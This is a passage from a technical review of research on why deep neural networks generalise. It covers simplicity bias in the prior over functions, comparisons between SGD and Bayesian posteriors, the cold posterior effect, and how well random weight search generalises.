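Mingard and colleagues repeated the weight-width test on images, using 1,000 training images from MNIST and 5,000 from CIFAR-10. The networks had two, five or ten layers of 200 tanh units, and training stopped at zero training error. Error on new images rose with σ_w and with the number of layers, both of which make a tanh network more chaotic. The effect was larger on MNIST. The error axis in their plots runs from 10 to 70 per cent for MNIST but only from 56 to 68 per cent for CIFAR-10, where guessing would give an error of 90 per cent.

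When the researchers corrupted some of the MNIST training labels, making the target more complex, the σ_w = 1 network lost much of its advantage over the σ_w = 2 network. The Boolean networks had shown the same pattern.

The researchers could estimate the prior over complexity for the images, but not the likelihood. With 1,000 test images and ten categories, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the test set, too many to search for the best functions at each complexity. The complexity measure is also weaker than in the Boolean case, because it depends on how the network labels points near each image as well as the images themselves. The image results therefore confirm the direction of the effect but don't test the Bayesian prediction of what SGD finds.

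In a later chapter of the thesis, Mingard extended the test to MNIST with two labels. The networks had ten layers of 1,024 tanh units, and σ_w ranged from 0.75 to 5. Mingard fitted a power law to each prior, P(f) ∝ 1/rank^α, where α = 1 is Zipf's law. As σ_w increased, α fell towards zero and accuracy on 10,000 test images also fell.

The same chapter includes a proof, mainly the work of Mingard's co-author S. Ridout, that a prior with α below 1 limits how well a Bayesian learner can do, even if the prior ranks the functions in the best possible order for the target. If the learner trains on a fraction q of a very large set of inputs, the lowest possible error ε on the rest satisfies

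ln(1/ε − 1) = α ln(1/((1 − q)ε) − 1).

With half the inputs in the training set and α = 0.5, the lower bound on the error is 29 per cent. The measured errors lay between this bound and an approximate upper bound. The upper bound is weaker evidence, because Mingard set one of its unknown quantities by assuming that it matched the result at σ_w = 1.

### Peer review and later work

The 2023 preprint already contained the main Boolean and image experiments. Its title was a question about whether deep networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor, which became a statement that they do in the 2025 *Nature Communications* version. The preprint's abstract described the bias as "strong enough to counteract" the growing number of complex functions, but according to the published abstract, the bias "exactly" counteracts it. The measured P(K) at σ_w = 1 is nearly flat, which supports an approximate cancellation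 better than an exact one.

Peer reviewers prompted several of the checks described above. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer asked for weight widths below 1 and for tests of how ReLU networks generalise as σ_w changes. Another suggested that the paper would be stronger with a statistical test showing no significant difference between the predicted and observed histograms. The researchers added statistical tests, but most of these showed a significant difference.

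A third reviewer rejected the paper, arguing that nobody uses ten-layer networks of width 40 on seven Boolean variables and that the title should describe only that case. The researchers compared their system to the Ising model, a simplified model of magnetism that physicists use because it captures the main effect. They also added an experiment with 128 input bits and up to 16,384 training examples. Networks with σ_w = 1 or 2 learned to copy the first input bit, and with enough data some networks with larger σ_w began to learn this too. None could learn the most complex targets from that amount of data. The experiment extends the contrast between simple and complex targets to a much larger system, but the researchers again did not calculate the posterior.

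More recent studies examine when a simplicity bias helps. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) studies fully connected networks and transformers on noisy parity tasks, and *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) compares the bias's role across different types of image task. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) varies the bias by learning a new activation function for each dataset. An activation function is the rule that turns a unit's input into its output. Some of the learned functions generalised better than ReLU, so the simplicity bias of a standard network isn't always best for the data.

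## How closely gradient descent follows the Bayesian posterior

The complexity histograms in the Boolean experiments did not show whether SGD finds individual functions in proportion to their posterior probabilities. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues directly compared the probability that SGD finds a function with that function's posterior probability, for several kinds of network and data.

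### Counting the functions that SGD finds

Most experiments used between 10⁴ and 10⁶ training runs, each starting from new random weights. The researchers usually stopped a run when the network first labelled every training example correctly, then recorded its labels on a fixed test set. Every run in an experiment had the same training set, so the functions the networks learned differed only in their test labels.

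In the main experiment, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units trained on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones. The test set had 100 images, which can be labelled as even or odd in about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways. More than half of these labellings contain between 47 and 53 errors, and only about one in 10²⁵ contains three or fewer. The networks trained by SGD averaged fewer than two errors.

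### Estimating the Bayesian probabilities

For the Bayesian side, Mingard and colleagues used the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide network. Their method depended on the loss.

With squared error, the training labels become targets of +1 and −1, and the likelihood is a narrow Gaussian around each target. The posterior over the network's outputs is then also Gaussian. Its mean at a new input x is

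K(x,X) (K(X,X) + σ²I)⁻¹ y,

where X stands for the training inputs, y for their targets, K for the kernel, I for the identity matrix and σ² for the variance of the likelihood, which they set to 0.002. They drew outputs for the 100 test images from this posterior, converted each output to a label according to its sign, and counted the resulting functions. Both sides of the comparison are therefore counts.

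With cross-entropy loss, the researchers used the zero-one likelihood, so the posterior of a function f that fits the data is P(f)/P(S). They estimated both probabilities with expectation propagation, which approximates an intractable distribution with a Gaussian. This method can assign a probability to functions too rare to appear in any sample.

### How well the probabilities agreed

In the main MNIST experiment, which used squared error and compared a million SGD runs with a million Bayesian draws, 913 functions appeared in both samples. They accounted for 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the Bayesian draws. For most of them, the two probabilities differed by less than a factor of ten, which is small here because the average probability of a function is about 10⁻³⁰. The same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of both samples. The average test error was 1.88 per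 cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process.

The 913 functions provide fewer than 913 independent pieces of evidence. Mingard and colleagues found that a few test images caused most of the errors, and that errors on different images were nearly independent. If a method mislabels one image 60 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, it will mislabel both about 6 per cent of the time. Just ten difficult images give 1,024 combinations of correct and incorrect labels. Two methods that mislabel each difficult image at about the same rate will therefore give similar probabilities to hundreds of functions.

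A comparison with the neural tangent kernel suggests that SGD and the Gaussian process do not agree this well merely because both are accurate and some digits are hard to read. The kernel, which describes gradient descent with infinitely small steps in an infinitely wide network, had an average error of 1.69 per cent, between those of SGD and the Gaussian process. Yet a sample of 10⁷ functions from it missed functions that made up about a third of the SGD runs. The Gaussian process matched SGD considerably better, even though the tangent kernel is the one derived from gradient descent.

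The next table shows the squared-error experiments in which the researchers sampled functions from both gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior. The last two columns give the share of each sample made up of functions that appear in both. An LSTM is a type of network for sequences such as text, and the ionosphere data are radar measurements.

| Network and data | Optimiser's error | Bayesian error | Shared part of optimiser's runs | Shared part of Bayesian draws |
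|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.7% | 99.96% |
| Fully connected, ionosphere | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| LSTM, film reviews | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Fully connected, MNIST with 20% of training labels randomised | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

The overlap is lower for film reviews partly because the researchers could do only 2,200 training runs there. On the ionosphere data, almost every function that the optimiser found also appeared in the Gaussian process samples, but more than half of those samples were functions that the optimiser never found.

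The match fails in the last row, where a fifth of the training labels were randomised. SGD still found nearly all the functions with high posterior probability, but about three-quarters of its runs ended at functions that the Bayesian sample didn't contain, and its error was more than twice the Bayesian error. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to a flatter posterior. Almost any search will mostly find the same few functions if they are vastly more probable than the rest, but the details of the search matter more when the differences in probability are smaller.

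The amount of training data has a similar effect. With 1,000 MNIST images, the functions found by the Gaussian process made up about 40 per cent of the runs of Adagrad, a variant of SGD. With 5,000 images, the overlap was much larger. The evidence is therefore strongest for clean labels and plentiful data, where the posterior is most concentrated. In an extreme case, using a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), both methods found the same function more than 99 per cent of the time. This shows that they agree on the most probable function but gives almost no information about the others.

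### Optimiser, batch size and loss

Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop are variants of SGD that adjust the step size for each weight. The Bayesian posterior is the same for all of them, so any difference between their results must come from the optimiser. Mingard and colleagues trained the MNIST network with cross-entropy loss and batches of 128. They stopped some runs at zero training error and continued others for 64 more passes through the training set.

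| Optimiser | Test error, stopping at zero training error | Test error after 64 more epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Adagrad | 2.63% | 2.19% |
| Adam | 2.20% | 1.73% |
| Adadelta | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| RMSprop | 1.02% | 1.01% |

The function probabilities for all four optimisers correlated well with the Bayesian ones. But RMSprop's error was less than half of Adam's, mainly because RMSprop reached a few very accurate functions more often. The gap is about one image in a test set of 100, which is too small to conclude that RMSprop is better in general.

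Changing the batch size had effects of similar magnitude. With Adam, the error rose from 1.13 per cent for batches of 32 to 2.20 per cent for batches of 128 and 2.67 per cent for batches of 512. Quadrupling the step size for batches of 512 lowered the error to 2.14 per cent and brought the probabilities of the most common functions close to those for batches of 128. With squared-error loss, by contrast, networks generalised better when trained with larger batches.

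Training beyond zero error also brought the function probabilities closer to the Bayesian estimates, so the earlier match doesn't depend on stopping as soon as the network fits the data. If anything, stopping then leaves some of the optimiser's bias.

### Why descending might resemble sampling

In linear regression, gradient descent can sample exactly from the posterior. Consider a model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, Gaussian starting weights and one training example, x = (1, 0) with target 1. Gradient descent on the squared error moves w₁ to 1 but leaves w₂ at its random starting value, because w₂ has no effect on this example. Bayes' rule also sets w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ with its prior distribution. As Mingard and colleagues recount, Matthews and others showed in 2017 that this match holds for linear regression generally. The result also holds for a very wide network if training changes only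 the last layer, since the output is linear in those weights.

When all the layers train, the argument is only heuristic. The probability that SGD finds a function depends on the function's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training leads to it. A basin is not the same as the volume of weight space that expresses the function, but if volumes vary by many orders of magnitude, functions with large volumes will probably also have large basins. Mingard and colleagues compare this to evolution, where random mutation tends to reach common structures first, even if rarer ones would be fitter. If the argument is right, SGD should match the Bayesian posterior less closely when the volumes are more similar, as happened with randomised labels.

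Another way to sample from the posterior, taken from physics, is to add suitable random noise to each small gradient step. If we run this for long enough, the weights visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. But the noise in SGD comes from the choice of batches and is stronger in some directions than others, so it doesn't lead exactly to the posterior. The networks in these experiments also stopped training when they first fitted the data, probably long before their weights could settle into a stable distribution.

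### Errors in the Bayesian estimates

The Bayesian probabilities are approximations, so a good match with SGD might be partly accidental. Expectation propagation tends to make probabilities too small. When Mingard and colleagues used it to add up the probabilities of all labellings of the MNIST test set, the total was about 0.1 instead of 1. Before comparing the estimates with SGD, they multiplied the estimates for each system by a constant: 3.6 for the MNIST network, 97 for the ionosphere data and 115,000 for the film reviews. Multiplying by a constant preserves ratios, so those comparisons test whether the relative probabilities agree, but not the absolute ones.

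The squared-error results avoid this problem because the researchers could sample the Gaussian process directly. But these results are weaker in another way, since a squared-error likelihood doesn't give exactly the zero-one posterior that the training factor is based on.

To check both methods, the researchers returned to the small network with seven input bits. They drew random weights 10¹⁰ times and kept the networks that fitted 32 training inputs, which gives the zero-one posterior without a Gaussian process. Across the target functions they tried, SGD's probabilities were similar in size to these posterior probabilities. With cross-entropy loss, SGD found the most probable function about twice as often as random sampling did. A factor of two is tiny compared with the range of the prior, but it can noticeably change the average error when that function already has a large share of the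 probability.

Sampling from the squared-error Gaussian process also agreed reasonably well with the random draws. Expectation propagation worked for the simplest targets and failed badly for the more complex ones. For the most complex, it never produced the same function twice. The cross-entropy comparisons on images are therefore less trustworthy than the squared-error ones. The check was limited to targets that random networks produce fairly often, because otherwise even 10¹⁰ draws would have yielded too few networks that fit.

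### Small test sets and rare functions

A test set of 100 images is very small, but counting functions on larger ones quickly becomes impossible. Mingard and colleagues note that doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs needed. If a network has a 10 per cent chance of producing its most common labelling on 100 images, the chance is about 1 per cent on 200 similar images and about one in ten billion on 1,000. They repeated the MNIST comparison on a second set of 100 images and found a similar correlation. Since errors on different images are nearly independent, they argue that agreement on small test sets should carry over to larger ones. This is plausible for MNIST, but it assumes that the independence they measured on 100 images also holds on larger sets.

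Counting also can't estimate the probabilities of functions that SGD almost never reaches. The Gaussian process gives labellings with many errors extremely low probabilities, and the researchers only conjecture that SGD does the same. In the main experiment, the missing estimates hardly affect the average error, because the shared functions account for nearly all the runs. They would matter more for a claim about the whole distribution, such as the formula for the training factor at every level of error.

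### Feature learning

A deeper objection is that the infinitely wide network, unlike real networks, doesn't learn features. Its kernel depends on the architecture and the inputs but not on the labels, so training can't change it. In real networks, the hidden layers change during training to represent properties of the input that help with the task. For example, the early layers of image networks come to detect edges and textures.

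Features can make an enormous difference. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, compared trained networks with their tangent kernels. (The paper, whose co-authors include Mingard and Louis, is also listed as *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks*.) They used three tasks:

- staircase functions, which are sums such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each term adds a variable to the one before;
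- multi-index functions, which depend on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input;
- CIFAR-10 photographs.

The feature-learning gap is the kernel's test error minus the network's. On the staircase and multi-index functions, the network's error dropped below the kernel's after about 1,000 examples and eventually became orders of magnitude smaller. On CIFAR-10, the two had similar learning curves up to about 10,000 examples.

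Mingard and colleagues trained on 10,000 images in their main comparisons. If MNIST resembles CIFAR-10 in this respect, learned features make little difference to accuracy in those comparisons, so the results can't show whether SGD still follows the Gaussian process on tasks where features matter. It almost certainly doesn't for the staircase functions, because the Gaussian process also has a fixed kernel, and Göring and colleagues list many tasks on which kernel methods need far more data than networks do.

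This doesn't yet refute the Bayesian picture, which concerns the posterior of the actual network. A finite-width network has a different posterior from its infinite-width limit, and that posterior can involve feature learning. Göring and colleagues cite several theories that treat the kernel of each layer in a Bayesian way, and a 2025 theory of feature learning in convolutional networks by Aiudi and others. Ariosto derives such a posterior for networks whose width grows in proportion to the training set, the usual situation in practice. For a network with one hidden layer, the result includes a formula for test error on regression tasks.

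The infinite-width limit assumes that the width is much larger than the training set. Mingard and colleagues' MNIST network was far outside that regime, with 1,024 units per layer and trained on 10,000 images, yet the Gaussian process still predicted its functions well. Finite-width effects must therefore have been small on that task. On a staircase task they might be large, or SGD might depart from the finite-width posterior as well. Distinguishing these possibilities requires comparing SGD with the posterior of the same finite network.

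Göring and colleagues also show that the amount of feature learning is a poor guide to its usefulness. They measured how much the tangent kernel changed during training with correct labels and with shuffled ones. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the change was about the same for both, although a network can't learn anything useful from shuffled labels. On staircase functions, the kernel changed more with correct labels, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed that difference and barely affected the test error. A large change in the hidden layers therefore doesn't by itself show that training found better functions than the initial kernel would have.

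### Cold posteriors

We can avoid the Gaussian process by sampling the weights of a finite network directly. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, did this by adding noise to gradient steps, as in the physics argument above. They averaged the predictions of the sampled networks and compared the result with a single network trained by SGD. They also varied a temperature T in the posterior over weights θ:

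p_T(θ|S) ∝ [P(S|θ) p(θ)]^(1/T).

A temperature of T = 1 gives the standard Bayesian posterior. Lower temperatures concentrate the posterior on weights that already have a high probability. Setting T = 0.1 is equivalent to counting every training example ten times and dividing the variance of a Gaussian prior by ten.

At T = 1, the averaged predictions were worse than the single SGD network's on both photographs (CIFAR-10) and film reviews. Lowering T improved them. On the photographs, even T = 0.0001 gave better results than SGD, and on the reviews the best temperatures were roughly between 0.01 and 0.2. This improvement is called the cold posterior effect.

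If SGD drew networks from the posterior at T = 1, we would expect an average over many draws to do at least as well as a single draw. The result is good evidence that SGD doesn't sample from that posterior. But that posterior uses the cross-entropy likelihood, which mistakes lower but don't reduce to zero. If a network gives the correct label of a training image a probability of 10 per cent, its likelihood for that image is a tenth of that of a network that is certain of the label. Under the zero-one likelihood, the first network would have a likelihood of zero if it chose a wrong label.

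Mingard and colleagues describe their zero-one likelihood as a "low temperature" version of cross-entropy, so in effect they had already cooled the posterior they compared with SGD. Their description is only roughly accurate, because lowering the temperature of cross-entropy to zero selects the most confident networks, while the zero-one likelihood ignores confidence. Still, the two papers test different posteriors, so both sets of results can be right.

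Wenzel and colleagues tested possible causes of the effect. Their sampler passed accuracy checks, and on artificial data they generated from the prior, T = 1 worked best, as theory requires. Changing the batch size didn't remove the effect. It became stronger in deeper and wider networks, so results from small networks may not hold for large ones.

They also concluded that the prior was poor, because random weights made their image network assign nearly all CIFAR-10 photographs to the same few categories. But the priors that the Oxford group measured also favour near-constant functions, and the zero-one likelihood eliminates these once the training set contains enough categories. A network with such a prior can therefore still generalise well.

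In another experiment, they trained a network with SGD, switched to posterior sampling for 500 epochs, then switched back to SGD. The final accuracy was the same as after ordinary training, so sampling at T = 1 had left the weights in a region where SGD could still find good functions. The samples may perform worse largely because noise keeps them from settling.

### Explanations for the effect

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that the usual priors greatly overestimate how noisy the labels are. The labels in datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 have been carefully checked, so labeling the same image again would add little information. A Bayesian model that assumes noisy labels gives each label too little weight, and cooling the posterior corrects this. Their explanation fits well with the zero-one likelihood, which assumes no label noise.

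In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020), Andrew Wilson and Pavel Izmailov call the benefit of cooling the posterior "neither surprising nor discouraging". They argue that changing the temperature can express a belief that the model is wrong in some respect. They also claim that a cold posterior is equivalent to an ordinary posterior with a different likelihood, but Wenzel and colleagues reject this.

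Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, attribute the effect largely to data augmentation, which adds flipped or shifted copies of training images. Augmentation gives the network more information than the original images contain, but the likelihood doesn't properly account for this extra information. When they turned augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' code, the effect disappeared.

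Augmentation can't explain the result on film reviews, because Wenzel and colleagues didn't use it there. Izmailov and colleagues sampled the same type of text network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower and more exact method, and found that T = 1 gave the best accuracy of the temperatures they tried. They also used a prior variance of 1/40 instead of 1, but their networks did better than SGD at every prior variance they tested. This suggests that the sampling method is the more likely cause of the disagreement.

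*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) tested four families of priors over weights with several fast approximations to the posterior, at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 without augmentation. The choice among these priors made little difference to the cold posterior effect. The choice of approximation mattered much more. The effect was strong for methods that treat every weight as independent, and it varied for a method that fits a Gaussian around one trained network.

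Cheng and colleagues also cite work showing that the effect can persist when the model handles augmentation properly, so no single cause accounts for every case. The Bayesian account depends on the prior over functions, which often barely changes when the distribution of individual weights changes, as Valle Pérez and colleagues found for their small ReLU network. This limits how much Cheng and colleagues' finding about priors counts against the account.

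### Long-run sampling of a real posterior

Izmailov and colleagues also provide the most thorough comparison between SGD and the posterior of a finite network. They used 512 specialised processors to sample from the posterior of a 20-layer residual network on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. This took as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training. They ran three chains, or sequences of samples, each from its own random start, and averaged the predictions of 720 sampled networks.

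The table shows each method's accuracy and how often its predicted category matched the posterior average's. The first row compares one chain with the other two, so 94 per cent is about the best agreement we could expect.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with the posterior average |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of posterior samples | 89.6% | 94.0% |
| 50 SGD networks, averaged | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% |

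The row for a single SGD network doesn't show whether SGD departs from the posterior, because a single posterior sample would also differ from the average of many. It is fairer to compare the average of 50 SGD networks with the posterior average. If the two averages made unrelated errors, they would agree on about 79 per cent of images. They agree on 91.5 per cent, so they make many of the same mistakes. They still agree less than the chains do with each other, and the difference is clearer in the predicted probabilities. Measured by total variation, a distance that runs from 0 to 1, the SGD average was 0.115 from the posterior average, compared with 0.074 for a single chain.

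Izmailov and colleagues found a larger difference on blurred or otherwise corrupted images. Averaging the predictions of the 50 SGD networks gave 77 per cent accuracy on these images, while averaging those of the posterior samples gave 71 per cent, about the same as a single SGD network. The two averages agreed on 79 per cent of the images. SGD and the posterior can therefore give similar accuracy on familiar data but behave quite differently when the inputs change.

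Part of the disagreement may come from the posterior samples themselves. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the three chains and found that their accuracy differed by up to 8 per cent on some types of corruption, much more than it varied within a chain. The chains were apparently still sampling different parts of the posterior, so there is not yet a reliable posterior average to compare SGD with on corrupted images.

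## Whether random search over weights generalises as well

Guess and check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training set, samples the zero-one posterior exactly and needs no Gaussian process. If generalisation comes mostly from the prior and the data, networks found this way should generalise about as well as networks trained by SGD. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed this as the volume hypothesis, which is that among the weights that fit the data, those that generalise well fill far more of weight space than those that don't.

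Random search takes 1/P(S) draws on average, and this number rises quickly with the size of the training set. With coin-toss labels, fitting 16 two-class examples would take 65,536 draws and fitting 32 would take 4.3 billion. Even if the prior were good enough that each new example eliminated only 2 per cent of the surviving networks, the fraction left after 10,000 examples would be 0.98^10,000, or about 10⁻⁸⁸. Direct tests therefore use a few dozen examples at most.

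### Tests with a few images

Chiang describes the main experiment in the slides for a talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*. The researchers used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The task was to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, given 2 to 32 training images. Some settings of the weights fit the training images but mislabel all 10,000 test images. Yet the networks found by guess and check did much better than linear models and about as well as networks trained by SGD.

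The researchers grouped the networks by training loss and compared random and trained networks with similar losses. They first normalised the weights in each layer, because scaling up the weights of a network that already fits the data lowers its loss without changing the labels it predicts. According to the slides, SGD "would perform much much better" without this grouping, because most of the random networks have higher losses. The result shows that random and trained networks are similar at equal loss, but the Bayesian picture also requires them to be similar on average.

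For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues used other gradient-free searches. One changes a single weight at a time, and another tries random points near the best network found so far. Both generalised about as well as SGD. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) trained an image network with 11 gradient methods and two gradient-free ones, and all 13 did far better than a linear model. Good generalisation evidently doesn't depend on one particular optimiser. But these searches improve a network step by step, so they may share a bias that independent random draws lack.

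Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the LeNet experiment and compared plain averages. Each method produced 2,000 networks that fitted the same 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7.

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check, weights between −1 and 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

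The starting weights that Chiang and colleagues chose held SGD back. They are so large that the network's outputs are large too, so the loss is already tiny once every label is correct. The gradients then almost vanish, and training stalls with the decision boundary close to the training images. Standard initialisation avoids this by scaling the weights to the size of each layer. Guess and check doesn't benefit, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network never changes the labels it predicts.

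Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. Although these networks already fitted the data, further training improved the test accuracy of almost all of them. So on this task SGD doesn't sample fitting networks in proportion to their prior probability. The prior still accounts for most of the improvement over chance, since random networks that fit the data score 33 percentage points above guessing and SGD adds another 13 or 14. But SGD makes only about a fifth as many errors as those random networks.

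Some of the gap comes from training past zero error, since Peleg and Hein trained for 60 epochs. After one epoch, the SGD networks had normalised losses similar to those of the random networks. They were still more accurate than random networks with the same loss, so the extra training can't explain the whole gap.

These results seem to conflict with those of Mingard and colleagues, who found that SGD and the Gaussian-process posterior had similar errors on MNIST. Peleg and Hein object that the Gaussian process requires infinite width. The amount of data is another likely reason for the difference, because Mingard and colleagues trained on 10,000 images instead of 16. With 16 images, many functions fit the data, so even a mild preference among them can change the average error a lot.

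### Making networks wider or deeper

The prior can explain the effect of a change in architecture if random and trained networks respond to it in the same way, but if only the trained networks respond, the cause must involve SGD. Peleg and Hein applied this reasoning to LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network, on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each setting, they collected 100 networks per method that fit the training data, and they repeated the experiment on four training sets.

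SGD generalised better as the networks became wider, while guess and check's accuracy and its chance of fitting the training set stayed about the same. The benefit of width in these experiments therefore comes from SGD, which found larger margins in wider networks. Even the narrowest network could express good functions, as it generalised much better after SGD training on 400 images, but SGD didn't find them with few images.

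Chiang and colleagues reported that greater width also helps guess and check, again by comparing networks with similar losses. Their normalisation divides the output by the product of the layers' weight norms, a quantity that isn't comparable between networks of different widths. Peleg and Hein divided instead by the steepest slope of the output at any training or test image. With that measure, the accuracy of random networks at a fixed loss fell as width increased. The overall average avoids the problem and showed almost no effect of width.

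Extra depth made guess and check worse, while SGD either got worse or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture. Because deeper networks were less likely to fit the training set by chance, they suggest that these networks produce more complex functions. The chance could also be lower because extra ReLU layers can shift the prior towards nearly constant functions, which can't fit a training set with two classes. Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is harmful in general, and sampling took too much compute for them to check whether random deep networks do better with more data.

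### A small network inside a large one

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that guess and check generalises well if the labels could have been produced by a teacher, a network much narrower than the one being sampled. A huge number of weight settings make the larger network compute the teacher's function, because most of its weights don't matter when it does so, and the function therefore has a substantial share of the prior.

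To see why that is enough, let p₀ be the total prior probability of functions with zero generalisation error. They fit every training set, so P(S) is never below p₀. A function with an error of at least ε fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Averaged over training sets, the posterior probability of all such functions together is therefore at most

(1 − ε)^m / p₀.

This argument doesn't use the annealed approximation. Buzaglo and colleagues reach a similar result by treating guess and check as a choice from a list of about 1/p₀ random functions. They show that a single draw has an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

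m > [ln(1/p₀) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε.

The remaining step is to show that p₀ isn't too small. Suppose that each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. The large network has d₀ inputs and d₁ hidden units, and the teacher has only d₁* hidden units. To copy the teacher, d₁* units of the large network must have the teacher's incoming and outgoing weights, and the outgoing weights of the other units must be zero. The incoming weights of those other units can be anything. This fixes d₀d₁* + d₁ weights, so

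p₀ ≥ Q^−(d₀d₁* + d₁).

If a network has 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and four possible values per weight, copying a teacher with five hidden units fixes only 1,500 of its 101,000 weights. About 21,000 examples then guarantee an error below 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A classical bound that counts every setting of the large network would require about 1.4 million.

For deeper networks, the number of examples needed is roughly the geometric mean of what the two networks' sizes would suggest. It is much smaller if every unit has its own scaling factor, as in many practical networks. Setting that factor to zero switches off the whole unit, so the number of examples needed grows only linearly with the width of the large network.

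It is unknown whether real tasks have such teachers. ResNet18, a residual network, has about 30 per cent error on the ImageNet photographs. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that their formula would match this performance only if the teacher had no more than about 241,000 weights, with an eighth as many channels in each layer as ResNet18. The calculation is only a rough guide because the theorem covers two labels and ImageNet has a thousand.

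The first version of the theorem also requires weights with a limited set of values, because the chance of copying the teacher exactly is zero if weights are continuous. Buzaglo and colleagues handled continuous weights for two-layer networks by assuming that the training inputs stay a certain distance from the teacher's boundaries. On ordinary Gaussian data, that distance was so small that the bound was no better than before.

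Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the result to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. They count all the large networks whose weights lie close enough to a copy of the teacher to give nearly the same outputs. For a network of width W and depth D, and a teacher of width w and depth d, the error after m examples is at most about

wdWD/m,

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here an error means an output that differs from the correct value by more than a chosen tolerance. The large network has roughly W²D weights, so its width matters much less than a count of its weights would suggest. The extra factor d appears because small changes in the weights can grow as they pass through the teacher's layers.

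Madhow and Wang also allow c of the training labels to be wrong. The proof adds a small component to the teacher that produces a narrow spike at each corrupted example. This larger teacher fits all the labels and is still correct almost everywhere else, and the bound becomes W(wD + c)d/m. If a constant fraction of labels is wrong, the best version of the bound is roughly W times that fraction. With a width of 100 and 1 per cent corrupted labels, the bound is therefore about 1 and guarantees nothing.

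Both papers give upper bounds on error that increase with the width of the large network. These bounds imply that a randomly chosen network that fits the training data can generalise despite having many spare weights, but not that it generalises as well as one trained by SGD.

### Where guessing fails as width grows

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) proves that guess and check becomes useless as the network widens when the task is to reconstruct a matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries. The matrix can be reconstructed if it has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few patterns. For example, if a 2×2 matrix of rank one has first row (1, 2) and its second row starts with 3, the missing entry must be 6.

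The learner represents its estimate as a product of weight matrices,

W = W_d σ(W_(d−1) … σ(W₁)),

where d is the depth, σ is an activation function and the inner matrices have width k. Alexander and colleagues measure test error only on combinations of entries that are independent of the training measurements.

Their first theorem covers activations with σ(−x) = −σ(x), such as tanh or no activation, and a broad class of symmetric priors over the weights, including Gaussian and uniform ones. As k grows, the probability of a low test error for a network that fits the measurements approaches the probability for a network drawn without looking at the data. For Gaussian weights, the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

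With two layers and no activation, each entry of W is a sum of k products of random weights. Entries in the same row share some of those weights, so their sizes are related, but less so as k grows. In the limit of infinite k, the entries are independent Gaussians, so fitting three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix gives no information about the fourth. This is like the uniform prior over Boolean functions, under which training labels give no information about unseen inputs.

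Gradient descent can still solve the problem. Alexander and colleagues cite an earlier theorem for two-layer networks with no activation function, which applies when the measurements roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. Under that condition, gradient descent from very small random weights reaches a low test error with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows.

However, the comparison changes the variance of the starting weights as well as the search method. The theorem for gradient descent requires a variance that shrinks at least as fast as k^(−13.5), while guess and check uses a fixed variance before the usual scaling. If we drew weights from the much narrower distribution and kept only those that fit the data, we would mostly keep the smallest weights that can fit it. In a two-layer product, small weights favour matrices of low rank. Some of the advantage may therefore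 come from the scale of the starting weights, although finding a fit by guessing at that scale would be hopeless in practice.

Depth has the opposite effect. The second theorem applies only to targets of rank one and norm one. It assumes no activation, suitable measurements, and Gaussian weights rescaled so that their product has norm one. Among networks of depth d that fit the measurements to a given tolerance, the fraction whose test error exceeds a constant multiple of that tolerance is at most of order 1/d. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, because it stretches one direction far more than the others. The prior of a deep network therefore favours matrices close to rank one, like the target.

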